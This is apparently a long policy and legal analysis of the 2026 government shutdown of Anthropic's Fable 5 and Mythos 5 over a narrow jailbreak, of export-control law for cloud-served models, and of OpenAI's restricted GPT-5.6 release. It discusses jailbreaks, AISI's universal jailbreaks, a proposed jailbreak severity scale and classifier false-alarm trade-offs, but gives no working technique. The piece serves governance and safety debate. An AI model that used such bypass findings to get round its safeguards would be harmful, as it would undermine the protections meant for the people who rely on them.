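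A stricter classifier can produce many false alarms because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send one million requests and 100 of them are harmful. The looser setting catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, while the stricter setting catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

| Illustrative result | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
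|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The stricter setting blocks nine more harmful requests and 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 4,400 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the classifier blocks a share *t* of harmful requests and a share *f* of harmless ones, the harmful share of blocked requests is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on the false-alarm rate *f*.

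Whether this is a good trade depends on what the nine requests could do. Thousands of slightly worse answers may be acceptable if one of those requests would have helped someone shut down a hospital. But the extra blocking achieves almost nothing if Opus 4.8 would have given the attacker the same help, which Anthropic says was true of the Amazon bypass. If so, the company accepted the new classifier's drawbacks mainly to satisfy the government.

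The fallback makes each false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. But false alarms heavily affect defenders, whose ordinary work resembles an attacker's. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner whose team found that standard terms in defensive work, such as references to catalogued software flaws, frequently triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic later reduced some of these drawbacks. It says that by August it was sending blocked requests to Opus 5, a newer model. Fable 5.1, which followed, blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 still trigger more easily than those on Opus 5.

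### Anthropic's four commitments

On 30 June Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the testers.

The company would also quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It would show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and it would join the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the June executive order.

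Anthropic promised dedicated teams and significant computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and let them test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the commitments go further than the executive order, because they include staff and computing power and cover national security risks other than hacking.

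No law requires the commitments, but they overlap with Lutnick's conditions, and Anthropic made them when he could reimpose the controls at any time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hurt the sale. Kessler made the pressure on other developers explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's dissemination if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

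### A scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute arose partly because officials and developers had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

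The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level if it seems too low for the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

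Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

Under this rule, the Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale that supports its own side of the dispute. That does not make the rule wrong, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But as more developers release models with strong hacking abilities, the baseline rises, and a jailbreak of any one of them scores lower even though attackers in general have become more dangerous.

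The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested different criteria four days before Anthropic published its own. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would also consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the answers are and how widely the technique could spread. It adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works only for a single question, for a whole conversation, or for long tasks the model carries out on its own. This addition is useful because AISI's early results on Fable 5 depended on that difference.

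CNAS would also have the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several developers and rate its severity. Officials would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to identity checks and, for the worst cases, an end to public access. In June the government demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and within hours it imposed the equivalent of the harshest option without publishing any comparison with other models. Anthropic's severity scale could have helped the two sides discuss the bypass, but a company can't be the only one rating failures in its own models.

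### Would the same standard halt all releases?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The technical part of this claim is well supported. CNAS considers all current models vulnerable in principle, and reports that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A universal jailbreak is far more serious than the narrow kind Anthropic described. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, GPT-5.5 should have been recalled too, but OpenAI kept selling it.

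One official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Under that rule, a jailbreak would matter only if it gave access to a sufficiently dangerous model. Existing products could stay on sale, and new ones below that level could be sold too.

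The leading developers would not have stayed exempt for long. GPT-5.5 was only months behind Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by September. If the government had required perfect safeguards for models at the Mythos level, it would soon have blocked every new frontier model from a major American developer.

It did not keep to that standard. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that still let through a small fraction of attempts to use one known technique, and other techniques probably remained undiscovered. OpenAI launched Astra after a government review even though some hacking-related jailbreaks had worked in the company's own tests.

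Anthropic's claim also does not account for a milder rule, under which a developer must repair a jailbreak promptly or suspend the model until it does. Sacks described the government's original request in roughly these terms. This rule would interrupt releases without ending them, but frequent interruptions could be almost as damaging. If researchers found one narrow jailbreak a month and each took 18 days to resolve, a model would be offline more than half the time. A developer could avoid most of this downtime by suspending the model only for severe jailbreaks and repairing minor ones while it runs, provided that the developer and the government agreed on which ones were severe.

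## Whether export-control law covers a model used over the internet

The Commerce Department could legally order Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Since 2009, the department had told cloud companies that providing computing services to foreigners was not an export. No court has settled the question for AI models, because the department withdrew its order before a judge could rule. The answer determines whether most of the June order had a legal basis and whether the department can stop any American developer from serving foreign customers with a single letter.

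### The letter and its two legal grounds

An is-informed letter requires one company to get a licence for a specified export. It takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are private and often precede public restrictions on the same buyers. The letter to Anthropic named no buyer and covered every foreign national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

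Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and directs the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress approved the use of letters.

But this power covers only technology that officials have identified through a process set out in the same section. The process involves several departments, which must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology and whether controls would work, and must allow public comment. Mayer Brown's analysis of the letter mentions no such identification of Anthropic's models. The text allows interim controls only for technology already "identified pursuant to" that process, though the government could argue that they exist for cases too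 urgent to go through it in full.

When setting the level of control, the Secretary must also consider which countries are already restricted and who might use the technology. A ban that treats a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service is hard to reconcile with this duty, although the Secretary only has to consider these factors. Jeffrey Kessler's testimony that the letter needed no formal approval from other departments also seems inconsistent with this provision, because the provision's identification process is designed to involve several agencies.

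The second provision, section 744.22(b), is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the act. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching military intelligence in certain countries. These countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as others under the strictest US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial.

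This rule applies to any item subject to the regulations, which under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* generally means any item in the United States. BIS therefore did not have to put Anthropic's models on a control list first. Mayer Brown also thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

The difficulty is the order's breadth. The rule targets organisations such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. It defines a military-intelligence end use as work in support of such an organisation on weapons and other military items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter did not explain which of these uses the models made possible.

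The government would have to argue that any foreign customer might pass access to one of these organisations to defend a worldwide ban under this rule. This argument is more plausible for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, than for Mythos 5, whose partners officials could have assessed individually. But a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as an American as easily as pose as a Canadian, and the order did not restrict Americans. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

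Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Even a letter limited to Chinese and Russian users would therefore apply only if these users receive an export when they use the model.

### Is the model controlled technology?

Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, software or another technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things Commerce might control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. He considers the weights the best fit, but Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers.

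Commerce instead controlled the two models by name. According to Mayer Brown, no earlier control had applied to a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. The definition requires a link to a product or software that the models are needed to develop, produce or use, but the letter did not identify one.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of certain AI models to the control list under the number 4E091, and capped chip exports by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation".

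The August 2026 text of Part 734 still contains the rule's provision on weights produced abroad with advanced American chips. Mayer Brown and Tech Policy Press therefore describe the rule more accurately, as unenforced, than the commentators who often call it gone. Reviving it would not have justified the June order, because the rule controlled possession of weights, not use of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

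Anthropic had a possible defence in the exemption for published material. Part 734 exempts technology and software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and its examples include subscriptions open to anyone. This defence looks fairly weak, although the Harvard Law Review essay calls it plausible. The exemption fits open models much better than Anthropic's. Anyone could pay to use Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could obtain its weights or pass copies on, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

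### Is answering a prompt a release?

Under Part 734, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

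BIS's past statements support that view. When BIS updated its definitions for cloud computing in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. According to the Harvard essay, BIS added that potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

BIS had already issued three advisory opinions on cloud services:

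- In 2009 a company asked about renting out computing power on which customers run their own programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
- In 2011 BIS applied similar reasoning to foreign IT administrators at cloud companies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) discusses the opinion, under which an administrator's access to customers' data did not make the provider responsible for a deemed export.
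- In 2014 BIS considered software that customers use on an American server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, even if a foreign government used restricted encryption software in this way.

DeButts (2014) wrote that the last opinion completed the guidance on how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. Companies relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

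The government can distinguish its case from these opinions. The 2009 provider rented out computers and could not see what its customers ran on them, while Anthropic supplies the model that performs the customer's task. Part 734 also says companies should not rely on advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the regulations. The 2014 opinion is the most useful to Commerce because it said "there may be export of technology in this context" even though there was no export of software. A cloud service might therefore export knowledge in its answers while its software stays in the United States.

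### The government's best replies

Export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and when officials fear that a dangerous ability is leaking abroad, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it assumes that giving someone access to a model over the internet counts as an export.

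Commerce could try to prove that assumption by pointing to distillation, which lets a foreign company copy much of a model's ability from its answers without seeing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reports, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group might distil Mythos.

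The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code, which people can read, from its object code, the translated version a computer runs. An expert can do this laboriously, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a controlled release. Distillation also requires huge numbers of questions, so it would better justify limits on bulk use than a ban on every foreign user.

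Rozenshtein's theory concerns the model's answers. The regulations cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information needed to develop or use a covered item can also count as "technology" under them. An answer explaining how to build a covered cyberattack tool might therefore be controlled, and sending it to a foreign user would clearly release it.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes a similar argument about weapons and other sensitive technology. It reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably fall under the State Department's controls on military exports. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

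The article treats the developer as the exporter, because the developer decides who can use the model and which safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer. The exemption for published material would not always protect the developer either, because a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not a publication.

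This is the government's strongest argument, but it supports a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. The letter did not mention individual answers, and most of what people asked Fable 5 had nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein therefore thinks Commerce would need to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend partly on how serious the Amazon bypass was, which the two sides disputed. The theory would also apply to other companies' models that can write attack code, but the government reportedly had no plans to control those.

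### Deemed exports and three kinds of user

The deemed-export rule treats a release to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals" such as refugees. The rule covers only technology and source code, so the order's effect on foreigners in the United States depends on what they receive.

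The Commerce Department's case is strongest when a foreign engineer at Anthropic handles a model's weights. Suppose a French citizen on a work visa works with the weights of Mythos 5. She can inspect and copy them, so the government can plausibly claim that she has received the technology itself. Anthropic could object that weights resemble object code, since they are numbers that a computer runs and a person cannot read. It could also question whether a French engineer poses a risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

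Rozenshtein warns that using that power might lock out the researchers needed to fix a model's safeguards and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. Lutnick's 26 June exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees, which applied only to Mythos 5, explicitly covered deemed exports. Just Security's article on outputs suggests a milder approach, the technology control plan, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, the employer screens and trains its staff, logs what they do with sensitive systems, and audits their compliance.

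An Indian citizen studying in Ohio on a student visa uses the Fable 5 app to prepare for a statistics exam. If the server is in the United States, nothing crosses a border, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule. But the student receives an explanation of statistics and sees none of the model's code. If she became a permanent resident, the rule would no longer apply to her.

The case would be different if Fable 5 wrote her a working attack program in readable form. That answer would be source code, and giving it to her could be a deemed export if the program were subject to the regulations. This would justify controlling the answer, but not her access to the model for other work.

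A law firm in Toronto sends documents to Fable 5 through the API and receives summaries. Commerce does not need the deemed-export rule here, because sending an item out of the country is an ordinary export. However, only the summaries leave the United States. The 2014 opinion described nearly the same arrangement, in which a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, and found no export of software.

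The military-intelligence rule does not help Commerce much either, because Canada is not on its list of countries. It does cover certain named organisations wherever they are, so BIS could act against a Toronto company that it suspected of working for the GRU, but it would still have to show that the company was receiving an export.

If the Toronto firm receives an export, many of Anthropic's customers could become exporters too. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check whether their internal tools, software agents or sales systems sent requests from foreign employees to Fable 5. An American company could then break export law through such a system, even if no foreign employee had been given a Claude account.

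### Sanctions as an alternative

Sanctions law covers services more directly than export-control law does. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces the resulting sanctions. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard essay. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned cloud providers that they might need a Treasury licence to serve certain places or people. Sanctions could therefore restrict Russian users' access to a model without anyone having to decide whether a chat is an export.

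According to the essay, sanctions are nevertheless an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls. The most relevant emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873, deals with foreign threats to American communications technology. It was designed for imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries, which a ban on all foreigners does not do. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

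The sanctions act also contains the Berman Amendment, which protects the free flow of "informational materials". A court might decide that a model's answers, or even the model itself, qualify. The Harvard essay describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817(b)(4) bars the Secretary from applying section 4817's controls to technology described in the part of the sanctions act that contains the amendment. If Fable 5 is informational material, Commerce's first legal ground may also fail. The second ground, the military-intelligence rule, contains no such exception.

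### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a startup that makes litigation software, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. The company had employees in Canada, and its complaint in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, that using a model in the cloud was not a release, and that Fable 5 was protected informational material.

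Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Legion dropped the suit once foreign access returned, so the court decided none of its arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

This outcome suits the government because an order on doubtful legal ground can achieve its purpose before a judge examines it. A court may need months to reach a final decision, and in the meantime a company risks criminal penalties if it ignores an is-informed letter and loses revenue every day if it obeys. In this case Commerce obtained commitments from Anthropic within 18 days.

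### What a firmer legal basis would need

Commerce would need clear authority over remote access, a public definition of the models it controls, and limits tied to particular countries and users. The Remote Access Security Act would provide the authority. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The act was still a bill on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. The law firm Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

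Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they cannot legally buy. But IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the bill could also change how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats remote access to AI models. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the House version would let BIS control remote use that could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

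Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. It is some evidence, but limited, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies arguably already have. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the current act does not "explicitly" address remote access. BIS's own advice to cloud companies since 2009 weakens Commerce's position more than the bill does.

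The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would make it much easier to control the Toronto firm's access. It might also cover the Ohio student, because it defines remote access by the distance between the foreign user and the item and does not mention crossing a border. But BIS would still have to establish that a model is an item under its jurisdiction and decide which models to control.

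Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet permanently classified. BIS would set technical criteria that apply to every developer. Companies could then check a model against them before launch, and BIS would find it harder to single out a developer that officials disliked.

BIS would also have to choose between two standards that Hoefer describes. It could control only models that give an adversary something new, or any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. The second standard is easier to apply and lets officials act before an ability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Section 4817 seems to favour the first, because it requires officials to consider foreign progress and whether a control would work. Under that standard, Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model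 could reproduce the Amazon exploit would have been a strong argument against controlling Fable 5.

Export controls on a model's answers would need published guidance on which technical information they cover. Just Security's article on outputs recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technology and looser rules for other technology, because no developer can classify every answer or verify every user's nationality.

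Limits by country and user would target the risk Lutnick cited more closely. BIS could require licences for China, Russia and suspected intermediaries while exempting allies and vetted employees. Developers would still need a way to check who their customers are, but they might not have to shut down a model for everyone. The government would need a different kind of law to block a release to Americans as well, and several bills in Congress would provide one.

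## GPT-5.6 and the request for a limited release

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Export controls apply only to foreign users, but this request limited Americans' access too. OpenAI offered the model to about 20 customers on 26 June and released it to everyone on 9 July.

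### The request and the preview

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office of the president's science adviser, neither of which can forbid a release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, and the discussions began before Anthropic took its models offline on 12 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect that officials would approve each customer or that the release would start with so few.

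Sam Altman told staff about the request on 24 June. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information, which broke the story. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Wednesday. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* puts it more harshly, saying Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without the agencies' approval. The difference matters because Lutnick, unlike the two White House offices, had just used export controls to take a competitor's models off the market.

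OpenAI's public wording was milder than Altman's memo. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Executives told WIRED that they sent officials a list of customers and received feedback, but could not explain how officials judged the names (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). OpenAI did not name the customers, and it is not known whether officials rejected any. "Approval" could therefore have meant anything from careful vetting to a quick look at OpenAI's list.

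### How dangerous was GPT-5.6?

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and Sol is the most capable. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the new model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three sizes of the model "High" for hacking ability, one level below the "Critical" rating that GPT-6 Astra later received. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and produced parts of exploits but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

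Outside testers disagreed about how much Sol had improved on GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. Britain's AISI found that Sol completed The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5 and three for Mythos Preview when AISI tested it in April. But the security company Irregular rated Sol's hacking ability as equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. In Irregular's hardest set of tests, which required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205.

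The safeguards were more concerning. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks that the model carried out by itself. AISI's testers had help that real attackers would lack, including being able to see the safety system's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

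These findings make the government's treatment of the two companies look inconsistent. In June it forced Fable 5 offline over a bypass that Anthropic described as narrow, and the model returned to the market on 1 July. Later that month the government raised no public objection to GPT-5.6, although AISI had found more serious jailbreaks and expected others. Officials may have judged the models differently for reasons they have not published, or they may have accepted by July that no developer could prevent every jailbreak.

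### The July clearance

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. CAISI had run more tests, and OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

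Altman's account suggests that officials had more influence than this statement implies. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took part and that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Altman supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

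He did not describe the changes, but a difference between OpenAI's two system cards offers one clue. The summary in the July system card says OpenAI was taking "a more conservative approach", with safeguards for Sol that blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, does not include this point. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a less capable model. Officials may have asked for stricter safeguards, but OpenAI has not said so. The tenfold figure compares Sol's safeguards with those of earlier models, so they may have been almost as strict during the preview.

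The general release came 13 days after the preview began, about as soon as Altman had hoped. Part of that wait would probably have happened without the government's request. Four outside organisations had begun testing the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing after the preview started, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also said it had its own reason for a phased release, because tests could not predict every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. The request therefore most clearly affected who could use GPT-5.6 during those two weeks.

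### Why OpenAI agreed

A company can refuse a request that has no legal force, but it has to consider whether the government might then issue an order, even if officials never mention one. Suppose a delay would cost the company *C*, an order would cost it *L*, and refusing would raise the chance of an order by *p*. On cost alone, agreeing makes sense whenever *C* is less than *p* × *L*. If an order would cost ten times as much as the delay, agreeing makes sense when refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than 10 percentage points.

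OpenAI had a recent example to help it estimate *L*. Two weeks earlier, one letter from Lutnick had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models with a few hours' notice. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Lutnick's order as a licensing regime that could eventually affect other developers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that officials had made Anthropic a public example of what the government could do. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but this gave OpenAI little protection because a court would probably have taken longer to rule than the delay was likely to last.

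OpenAI also had business with the government. In February, it took on classified work for the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, so it knew how quickly a supplier could lose its position. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company, but said reports that it had offered 5% contained "a lot of inaccuracies". No public evidence links the contract or the talks to the decision on GPT-5.6.

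The government's goodwill could be valuable to OpenAI even without a threat. As early as May, sources at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that developers believed they needed to cooperate "to avoid more draconian steps". Agencies were still designing the voluntary review that Trump had ordered on 2 June, and OpenAI wanted to influence it. The company called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability" and said it was working with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

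Cooperation also gave OpenAI some political cover. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* pointed out that the company would be harder to blame if something went wrong with a model released with the government's involvement. But OpenAI lost time with paying customers while competitors were preparing new models.

### Persuasion or coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment limits their power to suppress speech through threats. In the leading case, *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers notices about publications it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to punish anyone and claimed it was only giving advice. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless found an unconstitutional "system of informal censorship", because the booksellers reasonably understood the notices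 as threats and their compliance was not voluntary.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously applied this principle again in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with the group because of its views. The Court asked whether the regulator's conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. According to the excerpt of the opinion on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, an official's power over the company is relevant but does not settle the question. The Court decided only that the NRA's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation.

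The Congressional Research Service explains that several appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Neil Gorsuch described them as only "guideposts" in his concurring opinion in *Vullo*. The table applies the four factors to GPT-5.6.

| Factor | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | Altman called the talks collaborative, but one report says Lutnick warned him | The wording of the request and of Lutnick's call |
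| Power over the company | The two White House offices had none, but Lutnick could impose export controls | Whether Lutnick was speaking for the White House |
| Whether the company felt threatened | OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary | What its executives said in private |
| Mention of consequences | No report describes an explicit threat | Whether anyone mentioned Anthropic |

The second factor points most clearly to coercion, especially if Lutnick gave a warning so soon after his order against Anthropic. OpenAI says it cooperated voluntarily, but this is weak evidence against coercion because a company that feared officials would have good reason to say the same. A court would need records of the calls and messages. Those would probably emerge only through a lawsuit, and OpenAI has had little reason to sue since the model went on sale.

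Even proof of a threat might not be enough, because *Vullo* concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and officials said they were worried about hacking. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but there is no similar evidence about GPT-5.6. A challenger would also have to persuade a court that a model's release or its answers count as protected speech.

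*Bantam Books* might help a challenger more, because the Court also objected to the lack of safeguards against suppressing lawful publications. In a law review article, Lakier (2026) stresses that this informal censorship operated "outside the reach of the formal system". The GPT-5.6 preview had a similar weakness, since a customer officials rejected would have had no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal. The publishers who sued in *Bantam Books* and the NRA, which sued in *Vullo*, were not the parties that officials had pressured. An excluded customer could therefore try to sue even if OpenAI did not, but it would still have to show that the restriction suppressed speech.

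### Who chooses the first customers?

The preview gave officials a say in who could use OpenAI's models, which the company had previously decided for itself. On 11 May it had announced Daybreak, a programme that gives cybersecurity teams access to its models for finding and repairing software flaws. The launch partners included Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Oracle, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, while defenders whose identity OpenAI had verified could use a version that refused fewer requests. The company also gave selected users a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

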